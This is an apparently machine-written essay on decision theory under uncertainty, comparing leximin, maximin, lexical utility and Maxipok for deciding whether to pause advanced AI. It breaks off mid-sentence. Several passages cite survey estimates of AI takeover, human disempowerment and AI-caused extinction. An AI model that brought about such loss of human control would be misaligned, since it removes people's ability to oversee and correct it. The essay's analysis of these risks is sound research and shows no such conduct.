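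People tend to draw more distinctions in fields they know well. An AI safety researcher might distinguish five ways of losing control and only two other hazards, while a pandemic expert might do the reverse. Leximin would then favor pausing with the researcher's list and building with the pandemic expert's, even if the two agreed about every fact.

Measuring doesn't settle what counts as equally fine either. Gustafsson refers to a long line of examples, going back to Joseph Bertrand in 1889, in which the way states are divided seems arbitrary. For a similar example in the running case, suppose the other hazard is a pollutant that builds up at a steady but unknown pace and kills everyone when it reaches a lethal level, which would take between 1 and 100 years. AI that people could control would remove the pollutant, and the pause would last ten years.

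The chooser could divide the possibilities by how long the pollutant takes to become lethal, using eleven intervals of nine years each. The pollutant becomes lethal during the pause only in the first interval, from 1 to 10 years. The chooser could instead divide them by how fast the pollutant builds up, which is between 1% and 100% of the lethal level each year, using eleven intervals of nine percentage points each. The pollutant then becomes lethal during the pause in the ten fastest intervals. Combining either list with whether people can control AI gives 22 states. Building is fatal in 11 states on both lists, while pausing is fatal in 2 on the first and 20 on the second. Leximin therefore ranks pausing above building on the first list and below it on the second, although both lists divide the same range of possibilities into equal intervals.

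Another idea is to use scientific classification, counting two states as different only if they involve different causal mechanisms. This would exclude frivolous splits, such as by whether it rains tomorrow. But mechanisms can be classified at several levels of detail. Pandemics can be treated as one kind of hazard, divided into viral and bacterial, or divided further by virus family. Each level is useful for some scientific purpose, but none is meant to make the number of kinds of pandemic comparable with the number of ways to lose control of AI. So a scientific classification can show that a distinction is real without showing that each side of it should count as one state.

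### Philosophers' rules for outcomes and states

Philosophers have studied the related problem of telling outcomes apart. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, so his preferences form a circle. But Maurice may say that staying home after refusing a mountaineering trip is a different outcome from simply staying home, because it would make him look like a coward. Listing that outcome separately removes the circle.

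Broome worries that if people may always draw such distinctions, no preferences could violate transitivity. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also discusses this danger of making the requirements of rationality vacuous. One of Broome's remedies is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This would stop a chooser from enlarging a set with meaningless labels, but it would still allow the refinement that added a 3 to building's set, since it is plainly rational to prefer freedom to dictatorship. It also does not limit the number of states.

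Mamou quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's condition that states "must leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Someone deciding whether to go to an Italian restaurant, for example, has to include whether it serves tiramisu if that matters to them. This condition rules out lists of states that are too coarse, but leximin also needs a limit on how fine they can be. Mamou argues that standard decision theory assumes the chooser's description already captures what is relevant and does not address whether that description is legitimate. This is less of a problem for a chooser with probabilities, because the two halves of a split state share its probability, so expected utility stays the same. Leximin, however, gives each half as much weight as the whole state had.

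Gustafsson considers a principle that would limit how finely states can be divided. Under it, two states are different if and only if some option has different outcomes in them. If only options the chooser actually has count, states 2a and 2b are the same, the original four states are the right ones, and leximin chooses building. But then adding an option that leximin ranks last can reverse the ranking of the other two. Suppose the chooser could also build AI with a crude safeguard that saves a few people in state 2a, an outcome worth 1, but doesn't prevent extinction in any other state. This option ranks last, but because it has different outcomes in 2a and 2b, those now count as two states, and leximin switches from building to pausing.

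For this reason, Gustafsson applies the principle to all possible options, not only the available ones. The ranking then no longer depends on which options are available, but the number of states probably becomes enormous. For almost any way of splitting a state, some possible option, such as a bet, turns out differently in the two parts. State 4, for example, would be split by whether it rains tomorrow, because someone could bet on the rain. The chooser needs a complete list before sorting it, and this principle gives no point at which the list is complete.

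### Equally likely states

The chooser could instead divide the possibilities into equally likely states. This would give a reason for counting states, because an option that is fatal in more of them would be more likely to end in extinction. It would also prevent the reversals, since the chooser could not split state 2 and leave the others whole. But if *n* equally likely states cover every possibility, each has a probability of 1/*n*. Comparing the numbers of fatal states, as leximin does, then means comparing probabilities of extinction, and the chooser is no longer in complete ignorance.

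The symmetry axiom already raised this question. Gustafsson replies that maximin satisfies symmetry too, but this reply works better for maximin than for leximin, because maximin does not depend on the number of fatal states. If nothing is worse than extinction, leximin always ranks an option that is fatal in one state above an option that is fatal in two others, even if the one state is far more likely than the other two combined.

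Having no reason to think one state likelier than another differs from judging them equally likely. A chooser can consistently have no view on how the likelihood of state 3 compares with that of state 2 or state 2a. But states 2 and 2a cannot both be exactly as likely as state 3 unless state 2b has no chance of occurring. Symmetry treats states 2 and 3 as interchangeable in the original table, and states 2a and 3 as interchangeable in the longer one. Gustafsson argues that if neither of two states is likelier, swapping their outcomes must leave an option equally good, because every gain is matched by an equal loss. But the gain and loss balance only if the two states deserve equal weight, and a chooser who knows nothing about their likelihood has no basis for saying that they do.

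Someone who wants to avoid numerical probabilities might instead rank the states by likelihood. Blume and colleagues describe such a rule, due to David Kelsey, in which the chooser compares two options in the most likely state and moves to the next most likely only if they tie. Suppose state 2 is the most likely and state 3 comes next. The chooser then picks pausing, because pausing is better in state 2. But if the chooser splits state 2 into halves that are each less likely than state 3, state 3 comes first, and the chooser picks building because building is better there.

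Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues avoid arbitrary divisions of the states by ranking each option's outcomes by likelihood instead of ranking states. But they find that the number of outcomes still matters. A very good outcome, added as the least likely possibility, should count for more when there is only one other outcome than when there are many, so the chooser again has to decide how finely to distinguish outcomes. To use likelihood without depending on how the states are described, a chooser would have to judge whether half of state 2, or a third of it, is still more likely than state 3. Someone who could make every such comparison would have something very close to numerical probabilities.

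## Why leximin is discontinuous and what that costs

Even if a chooser settles on one list of states, leximin's ranking can reverse when an outcome changes by an arbitrarily small amount.

Suppose that pausing in states 1 and 3 now leaves a tiny remnant of humanity surviving in misery, instead of ending in extinction. Let *e* be the value of that outcome, a number slightly above 0. An outcome includes everything that follows from it, so one in which the remnant rebuilt civilization would be worth far more than *e*.

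| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10 |
| Pause with a remnant | *e* | 6 | *e* | 6 | *e*, *e*, 6, 6 |
| Ordinary pause | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 6, 6 |

Leximin ranks the pause with a remnant above building because the pause's worst outcome is better. This holds whether *e* is 1, 0.001 or a billionth. But when *e* is exactly 0, the outcomes are the same as in the original table, and leximin ranks building first.

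Leximin violates continuity. Let *a*ₖ be the option (1/*k*, 6, 1/*k*, 6). Leximin ranks every *a*ₖ above building, and *a*ₖ approaches the ordinary pause as *k* grows. Continuity therefore requires the ordinary pause to be at least as good as building, but leximin ranks it lower.

Maximin avoids the violation because it ties the two options at the limit instead of reversing them. But if outcomes can vary continuously, every rule that breaks maximin's ties is discontinuous, including leximin, the protective criterion, set-based leximin and a comparison of best outcomes. Suppose a rule keeps all of maximin's strict preferences and also ranks *b* above *a* in some case where their worst outcomes are equal. If we raise *a*'s worst outcomes by any amount, the rule must rank *a* above *b*. It keeps that ranking as the amount shrinks, then reverses it when the amount reaches zero.

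### When numbers can represent leximin

Economists usually describe preferences with a function that gives each option a single number, with higher numbers for better options. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) reports, drawing on the work of the economist Hervé Moulin, that no such function exists for leximin on a continuous scale of outcomes.

No function *V* can represent leximin by giving better options higher numbers, even when there are only two states. Suppose one did, and take the options (*x*, 6) and (*x*, 10), where *x* can be any value between 0 and 1. Then *V*(*x*, 10) is greater than *V*(*x*, 6), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. If *y* is greater than *x*, leximin ranks even (*y*, 6) above (*x*, 10), so the gap for *y* lies entirely above the gap for *x*. Since no two gaps overlap and each contains at least one fraction, there would have to be a different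 fraction for every value between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because we can number the fractions first, second, third and so on, and Georg Cantor proved that there is no way to number all the values between 0 and 1 like this.

The problem with leximin arises because the worst outcome can take a continuum of values, each of which needs its own gap. Lexicographic order alone doesn't cause this problem. People compare decimals such as 0.274 and 0.279 lexicographically, by the first digit that differs, which works because each digit has only ten possible values. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (2026) even constructs a real-valued function for a lexicographic order on certain infinite sequences.

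If there are only finitely many states and outcome levels, a chooser can represent leximin by adding up penalties. The best level gets a penalty of 0 and the next level a penalty of 1. After that, each level's penalty must be more than *n* times the penalty of the level above it, where *n* is the number of states. One extra state at the lower level then costs more than having all *n* states at the level above. With four states, penalties of 0 for an outcome of 10, 1 for a 6 and 5 for extinction are steep enough:

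| | Sorted outcomes | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded pause | 0, 6, 6, 6 | 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 8 |
| Build | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary pause | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 | 12 |
| Certain extinction | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 | 20 |

Ranking the options from the lowest total to the highest gives leximin's order. If the remnant is added as a fourth level, it takes over extinction's penalty of 5, and extinction's penalty must rise above 20, say to 21. The pause with a remnant then totals 12 and building totals 42. The size of *e* doesn't affect these totals. Each further level added just above extinction again multiplies extinction's penalty by more than four, so with infinitely many such levels, no finite penalty is large enough.

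*Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations* describes this kind of representation as a sum of numbers of different orders of magnitude. *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fargier and Sabbadin, 2003) generalizes leximin with special kinds of expected utility. *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to decisions made in several steps.

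In a finite table, leximin gives the same ranking as a rule that treats the states as equally likely and uses a very steep scale of badness, so an observer cannot tell from someone's choices among those options whether they follow leximin or are just extremely cautious.

Real outcomes are finite too, as a defender might add, since the number of survivors is always a whole number. But with four states and a separate level for each number of survivors up to 8 billion, extinction's penalty would have about 4.8 billion digits, and nobody would arrive at such a number by judging how much worse extinction is than the survival of one person.

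A chooser can also approximate leximin with a continuous rule, the earlier one that weights sorted outcomes by position. Endriss uses weights of 1, α, α², α³ and so on. As α shrinks towards 0, the ranking approaches leximin's. In the table, the pause with a remnant ranks above building under this rule only if *e* is greater than 4α², which is 0.04 when α is 0.1 and 0.0004 when α is 0.01. A chooser who uses this rule is very cautious but still requires some minimum improvement in the worst outcomes before giving up better futures elsewhere. However, the chooser has to pick a value for α and needs a scale on which the gaps between outcomes are meaningful.

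### Lexicographic expected utility

One can give up continuity and keep the rest of expected utility theory. The usual version of that theory, which ranks gambles with known probabilities, has three axioms. The first is that the ranking is complete and transitive. The second is independence, which means that mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change how they compare. The third, the Archimedean axiom, is a form of continuity for probabilities. If *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* must be exactly as good as *q*. For example, some gamble between 10 and extinction must be exactly as good as a certain 6. Someone who would never risk extinction to get from 6 to 10, however small the risk, violates this axiom.

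Blume and colleagues describe what remains without it. For gambles over finitely many outcomes, a ranking satisfies the first two axioms if and only if there are utility functions *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ such that *p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when

[*u*₁(*p*), …, *u*ₖ(*p*)] ≥ₗ [*u*₁(*q*), …, *u*ₖ(*q*)].

Here *u*₁(*p*) is the expected value of *u*₁ under gamble *p*, and ≥ₗ is lexicographic order. The chooser compares expected values of *u*₁ first, uses *u*₂ only to break ties, and so on. The number of functions needed is always smaller than the number of outcomes.

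The proof finds the functions one at a time. The first two axioms ensure that some function *u*₁ never gives a preferred gamble a lower expected value, though it may tie gambles that the chooser ranks differently. Applying the same argument to those ties gives *u*₂. Each step leaves a set of ties with fewer dimensions, so the process ends.

Leximin fits this pattern if every state has the same probability. In the running table, let *u*₁ be −1 for extinction and 0 for anything else, and let *u*₂ be −1 for an outcome of 6 and 0 for anything else. The expected values of (*u*₁, *u*₂) are (−½, 0) for building and (−½, −½) for pausing, so building ranks first. These values are the state counts from the second definition of leximin, divided by four and negated. A leximin chooser therefore has a coherent ranking and lacks only a single number that summarizes it.

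### Two forms of hypersensitivity

In *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), Theron Pummer calls it "hypersensitivity" when a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another. For example, one additional mild obscenity might make a person deserve hell instead of heaven, or one fewer stubbed toe might make a life radically better than an otherwise identical one.

Not every sharp cutoff is hypersensitive in this sense. A feather placed on a balanced scale may set off a chain of events that knocks down a building, but the large difference is due to the whole chain, not the feather alone. This is why it matters that *e* already covers everything that happens to the remnant afterwards. If a few survivors would eventually repopulate the Earth, their survival would not be a slight difference, and it would be reasonable to give it great weight.

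Pummer also defines hypersensitivity as a matter of degree, without relying on the words "slight" and "radical". There is some hypersensitivity if a single change of one kind matters at least as much as any number of changes of a second kind could together, where the first kind of change is no larger than the second. The smaller the first change is relative to the second, the greater the hypersensitivity.

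Leximin is hypersensitive to an unlimited degree under this definition. Suppose an option is fatal in one state, with value 0, and gives 6 in all the others. Raising the 0 to a small positive amount *e* is a smaller change than raising a 6 to 10. But leximin lets one bad outcome outweigh any number of good ones, so it ranks (*e*, 6, 6, …, 6) above (0, 10, 10, …, 10) however small *e* is. Maximin, which is continuous, gives the same ranking, so a continuous rule can be hypersensitive too.

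The second form is specific to rules that break maximin's ties. If the chooser can judge outcomes only to the nearest 0.1, they can't distinguish a remnant worth 0.01 from extinction, yet leximin recommends pausing in one case and building in the other. More careful measurement doesn't solve this, because there is always a smaller *e* that the chooser would miss.

A continuous rule's verdict also changes at some point, but a mistake near that point matters less than it does under leximin. With α at 0.1, the continuous rule's verdict changes when *e* is 0.04. The two options have almost the same score near there, so choosing the wrong one loses little by the rule's own standard. Leximin's verdict changes as soon as *e* rises above 0, and on both sides of that change the winner would still win if its better outcomes were much worse. Pausing would still win with *e* just above 0 if its 6s fell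 to 1, and building would still win with *e* at 0 if its 10s fell to 6.01. A mistake about *e* too small for anyone to detect can therefore lead the chooser to reject the option that leximin ranks clearly higher.

Some people will find leximin's jump acceptable at extinction, but leximin also jumps elsewhere. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, allows that humanity almost dying out may differ in kind from humanity dying out, so a rule could reasonably treat the two very differently, though he argues that such rules have other problems. The two dictatorships compared earlier don't differ in kind, yet leximin jumps between them too. When both were worth 3, leximin chose building, but making the dictatorship under a pause even slightly better switched the choice to pausing.

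### Goods that people won't exchange and risks that they accept

Richter's suspicion that continuity is mainly a mathematical convenience has some support in how people think about value. Blume and colleagues trace the axiom to an idea in economics, going back at least to Francis Edgeworth, that a person will always give up some of one good for enough of another. That is plausible for apples and oranges, but many people deny it for some moral goods. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of killing an innocent person to spare others mild headaches, which many would call wrong however many headaches it prevented. Kant appears to have held a similar view about lying, which he thought impermissible even to protect others from harm.

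Smith explains why treating a death as infinitely bad fails to express such a priority. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Any positive chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so all three drugs rank as equally bad, just as building and pausing do under maximin. Lexicographic expected utility avoids this by recording deaths and headaches as separate dimensions and comparing headaches only when the expected number of deaths is equal. This keeps the priority and ranks the safest drug first.

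This defends some violations of continuity, but it fits leximin poorly. A life and a headache differ in kind, whereas leximin rules out trade-offs between larger and smaller amounts on a single scale. Someone can believe that no number of headaches outweighs a death without believing that a gain of 0.001 in the worst state outweighs the difference between 6 and 10 in all the others.

Bartha and DesRoches (2021), whom Stefánsson quotes, defend lexical rules on more practical grounds. They argue that in some high-stakes decisions the probabilities and values are too indeterminate for ordinary expected utility, and that people's preferences may be discontinuous over the range that matters in practice. A simple rule could then lead to better decisions even if the true values are continuous. Stefánsson accepts this as a possible reason to use such rules, but he finds it very hard to believe that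 the correct theory of value gives one consideration absolute priority.

The risks that people accept every day support his doubt. Smith imagines someone whose friend is getting a headache and who could drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. The drive has perhaps one chance in 100 million of killing somebody. Lexicographic expected utility forbids the drive, because any increase in the risk of death outweighs the headache, and would outweigh even a million people's headaches. Most people would make the drive without hesitation.

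Smith shows that the obvious repair, ignoring risks below some threshold, makes the verdict depend on how the chooser divides the outcomes. Suppose a friend with a headache could take one pill from an enormous pile in which exactly one is poisoned. If the chance of picking it is below the threshold, offering a pill is permissible. Now suppose ten pills are poisoned, and the chance of picking one of them is above the threshold. The chooser can still ignore the risk if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, but not if they count together. Leximin's verdict depended on description in the same way when the chooser split a state. Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable.

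Leximin is meant for complete ignorance, so its defenders can rightly object to the pharmacy example, since drivers have a fair idea of how dangerous driving is. But people also accept risks whose odds they cannot calculate. Stefánsson recalls that before CERN, the European physics laboratory, first ran its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics feared that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the critics' lawsuits. Stefánsson thinks CERN and the courts were right to let the experiment go ahead, but doubts that anyone could justifiably have been completely certain that the critics were wrong.

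Suppose stopping the experiment carried no risk of extinction. If the table includes a state in which the critics are right, leximin forbids the experiment, whatever physicists might learn in the other states. A chooser who uses probabilities could judge the chance too small to matter, but a leximin chooser can only leave that state out of the table. A possibility that nearly everyone dismisses therefore either decides the choice or has no effect on it.

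## Minimizing the probability of existential catastrophe as a tie-breaker

Leximin counts the states in which an option is fatal, regardless of how likely those states are. A chooser who has probabilities can instead pick the option least likely to end in catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches turned this idea into a complete decision rule to make the precautionary principle precise. Their lexical utility rule first minimizes the probability of catastrophe, then uses ordinary expected utility to choose between options that tie.

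### The rule and its ancestor in finance

The rule scores every outcome twice. The function *u*₁ is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not, while *u*₂ measures ordinary costs and benefits. Let *p*(*s* | *A*) be the probability of state *s* if the chooser takes option *A*. As Stefánsson sets out the rule, the chooser calculates two expected values:

EU₁(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *A*) *u*₁(*A*, *s*) and EU₂(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *A*) *u*₂(*A*, *s*).

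Option *B* is better than *A* if EU₁(*B*) > EU₁(*A*), or if these are equal and EU₂(*B*) > EU₂(*A*). Because *u*₁ takes only the values −1 and 0, EU₁(*A*) is the negative of the probability that *A* ends in catastrophe.

The chooser decides which outcomes count as catastrophes. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) points out that the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if none of the possible outcomes is a catastrophe. The paper also adds further levels for catastrophes of different kinds. The extended rule can represent both the view that nothing could justify locking up a suspect without a conviction and the view that preventing a terrorist attack could. A chooser could also use these levels to put extinction at the top, permanent dictatorship next and everything else below.

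John Chipman used the same structure in 1971 to model investment. In his model, which Blume and colleagues summarize, an investor faces several possible levels of wealth, the lowest of which is ruin. The function *u*₁ is 0 for ruin and 1 for every other level, and *u*₂ rises with wealth. The investor therefore minimizes the probability of ruin and compares expected wealth only between equally safe portfolios. For example, the investor prefers a portfolio with a 1% chance of ruin and modest returns to one with a 2% chance and enormous returns. Chipman also described people who first maximize their chance of reaching a target level of wealth, to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

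When several catastrophes are possible, the chooser also has to decide how to count them. In *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) minimize the expected number of catastrophes if these are equally bad and can happen together. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of causing two such catastrophes at once and another has a 15% chance of causing one. The expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.15, so they would choose the second policy. If the catastrophes are "terminal", meaning that nothing after them makes any difference, they instead minimize the probability that at least one happens, and would choose the first policy. Extinction is terminal, so someone worried about both AI and pandemics should compare policies by the probability that at least one of these kills everyone.

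Steel and Bartha were answering critics who said that precaution gives no guidance on how to divide resources among several dangers, or between those dangers and everything else. They argue that the rule can recommend balancing disaster prevention against other concerns. The rule gives absolute priority to preventing catastrophe, but at some point more spending on prevention may no longer lower the probability of catastrophe, and the rest of the budget is then free for other uses.

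### Leximin when all states are equally likely

When all states are equally likely, comparing counts of states is the same as comparing probabilities, so leximin first minimizes the probability of the worst outcome, then the probability of the next-worst, and so on.

The same procedure works when the states are not equally likely. Option *a* then beats *b* if, at the lowest level where their probabilities differ, *a* has the smaller probability. Splitting a state does not affect this version of leximin, just as it does not affect expected utility.

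If the states are equally likely, both options in the running table have a 2 in 4 chance of extinction, and leximin still selects building. The lexical utility rule also selects building. If the table's numbers serve as *u*₂, the expected value of *u*₂ is 5 for building and 3 for pausing.

The two rules disagree if building leads to a dictatorship worth 3 in state 3. A chooser who follows leximin then pauses, while one who follows the lexical utility rule builds, because building has the higher expected value, as it did with equal weights. But a lasting dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe, which is any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Building would then have a 3 in 4 chance of catastrophe, and the lexical utility rule would also favor pausing. The rule's verdict can thus depend on where the chooser sets the threshold for catastrophe, and Stefánsson criticizes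 it for this.

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives a simpler rule, which uses probability only to break maximin's ties. The chooser compares the options' worst possible outcomes and, if those are the same, their probabilities. If the probabilities are the same too, the options tie, however much better one of them is in the other states. Building and pausing therefore tie, since each has a 2 in 4 chance of the worst outcome. Unlike leximin, this rule never decides by the good futures, but it ignores them even when nothing else distinguishes the options.

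### When building wins and when pausing wins

Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities of the four states. Building ends in extinction with probability *p*₁ + *p*₂, and pausing with probability *p*₁ + *p*₃. Since *p*₁ appears in both sums, the lexical utility rule selects pausing if *p*₂ is greater than *p*₃ and building if *p*₃ is greater. If they are equal, the rule selects building because the table assigns a higher value to surviving with AI than to surviving without it.

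Now suppose that whether people can control AI is independent of whether another hazard strikes. Let *a* be the probability that people cannot control AI and *h* the probability that the other hazard strikes. Then *p*₂ = *a*(1 − *h*) and *p*₃ = *h*(1 − *a*), so *p*₂ > *p*₃ exactly when *a* > *h*. The next table compares the lexical utility rule with ordinary expected utility, using the values 0, 6 and 10.

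| AI uncontrollable (*a*) | Other hazard (*h*) | Lexical utility rule | Expected utility of building | Expected utility of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Build (after a tie) | 5 | 3 |
| 2% | 5% | Build | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| 5.1% | 5% | Pause | 9.49 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 5% | Pause | 9 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 5% | Pause | 5 | 5.7 |

With *h* at 5%, the lexical utility rule switches to pausing once *a* exceeds 5%, while expected utility switches at 43%. Only the 43% threshold depends on the stipulated values.

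Two precise probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so *u*₂ hardly ever matters, and the risk of extinction alone nearly always determines the choice. Leximin instead compares numbers of catastrophic states, which tie easily, and it breaks those ties by comparing the futures in which humanity survives.

The lexical utility rule also agrees with maximin when only one of two options could end in extinction, because any positive probability is greater than zero. It would still require canceling CERN's collider experiment if the critics had even one chance in a trillion of being right and canceling were perfectly safe.

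### Maxipok and the case against it

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It looks much like the lexical utility rule without *u*₂, but Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people pursuing the impartial good, not as a tie-breaker or an absolute priority. His argument, from the 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", relies on ordinary expected value. The future could contain so many good lives that even slightly reducing the probability of losing it outweighs almost anything else a person could achieve. He wrote that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare.

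MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject Maxipok even for people who care most about the far future. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the chooser wastes the time or money at stake. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, the gain from *x* over the baseline is

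(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

They call (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b the existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The rest is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

The main example against Maxipok is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Following Maxipok would mean creating the world government, although this lowers expected value by 4. Creating it would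 raise expected value only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The same formula applies to the running table, with pausing as the baseline, *a* at 10% and *h* at 5%. The existential impact of building is (0.90 − 0.95) × 6 = −0.3, and its trajectory impact is 0.90 × (10 − 6) = 3.6. Maxipok favors pausing because the existential impact is negative, but expected value favors building because the trajectory impact more than makes up for it. For someone who thought life with AI was only slightly better than life without it, at 6.1 against 6, the trajectory impact would be just 0.09, and expected value would also favor pausing.

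Trajectory impact would hardly matter if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action could lead to anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider several arguments for it. One is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually converge on the best way to live. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might deliberately avoid ever hearing the arguments. Another is that value has an upper limit low enough that most surviving civilizations would come close to it. But there seems to be no such limit on how bad things can get, so futures that contain great suffering could still differ enormously in value.

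Dichotomy would also follow if the best uses of resources were so much better than all others that only a civilization devoted to them would have much value. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about that premise. Even if it is true, different groups might divide up space, some pursuing the best uses and some not, and the total value could then fall anywhere between the extremes. This possibility seems hard to dismiss, since it requires only lasting disagreement, which history would lead us to expect.

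A separate defense of Maxipok is that the effects of everything short of extinction fade with time, even those of world wars and global dictatorships. MacAskill and Assadi answer that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, using backup copies to check that their goals had not drifted. They add that this defense would support a different rule, maximizing the chance that human-originating civilization survives. An AI that wiped out humanity might carry on that civilization. If it did, building would never be a catastrophe under this rule, so the rule would favor building whenever pausing carried any risk.

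### How much of the criticism applies to a tie-breaker

A defender could give a reply to these objections that works only for some kinds of tie. The reply is that the objections are aimed at people who put existential risk before everything else, whereas a tie-breaker applies only when other considerations don't settle the choice.

The criticism applies in full if the rule is used to break maximin's ties. In the world-government case, maximin already favors the world government, since only the alternative could end in extinction. Suppose instead that a world government would only lower the risk of extinction to 0.1%. Maximin then ties the options, and minimizing the probability of catastrophe selects the world government, although its expected value is about 94.9 and the alternative's is 99. Because maximin ties any two options that could both end in extinction, its tie-breaker decides most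 of the important choices.

If the rule breaks ties only between options with equal expected value, it can never lower expected value, so the criticism doesn't apply. But such ties are very rare, and a chooser who could calculate expected values would not have needed maximin.

The rule is most plausible when the chooser has some idea of the probabilities but cannot say which surviving future is better. Someone with no view on whether life with AI would be better than life without it doesn't know whether the trajectory impact of building it is positive or negative, and may reasonably decide by existential impact. The rule doesn't help with the world government, where the 5% loss is given. It may suit a pause better. A strictly enforced pause could bring the same kind of authoritarian control as the world government, but MacAskill and Assadi also list postponing advanced AI as a way to improve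 the long-term future, because it gives people more time to think before they make irreversible decisions.

To use this tie-breaker, the chooser still has to know which option is less likely to end in catastrophe. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objects that nobody knows this. Slowing AI development might reduce existential risk, but so might continuing it in the hope of solving the safety problem before someone less careful builds a dangerous system.

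### Estimates of the risk

No survey has asked for the probability of extinction if humanity builds advanced AI and the probability if it pauses. The nearest equivalent is a survey from May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. It asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and one in which it is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. These are the median answers:

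| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI if progress is slow. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is roughly 7%, though dividing one median by another doesn't give the exact median total. On these figures, slow progress carries about half the total risk of rapid progress.

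That is some evidence for pausing, but the figures are for slow AI progress rather than a pause, and for the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction. They also don't show what would happen if somebody deliberately slowed AI down, because forecasters who imagine slow progress may be imagining that a war or a recession caused it, and these bring dangers of their own.

For extinction itself, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on various hazards and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, so a small remnant would still count. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

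| | AI | Bioweapons | Nuclear war | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers warn that people who already think the risk is high are more likely to work in the field. A reader adds that answers in the 2022 tournament were even more spread out. The 5th and 95th percentiles for extinction from AI were about one in a million and 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

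Disempowerment explains part of the gap. One commenter on the 2026 survey puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies about a 9% chance of extinction. The commenter would therefore enter 35% into the lexical utility rule if a takeover that leaves people alive counts as a catastrophe, and 9% if it doesn't.

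AI researchers as a whole fall in between. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer in its 2023 survey was a 5% chance of something like extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the questions pushed people towards alarming answers. AI Impacts points out that it used four wordings, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. So the exact wording made little difference, but asking about extinction at all may still affect how people answer.

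None of these groups has a record of predicting unprecedented events many decades ahead. The superforecasters succeeded on questions that resolved quickly, so their lower figures don't deserve automatic trust either. The numbers are better treated as a record of how much informed people disagree.

### What the estimates imply for a temporary pause

A temporary pause postpones the risk from AI instead of removing it. Let *a* be the probability that AI built now would kill everyone, *a*′ the same probability after the pause, and *h* the probability that some other hazard kills everyone in the meantime. Minimizing the probability of extinction favors the pause if

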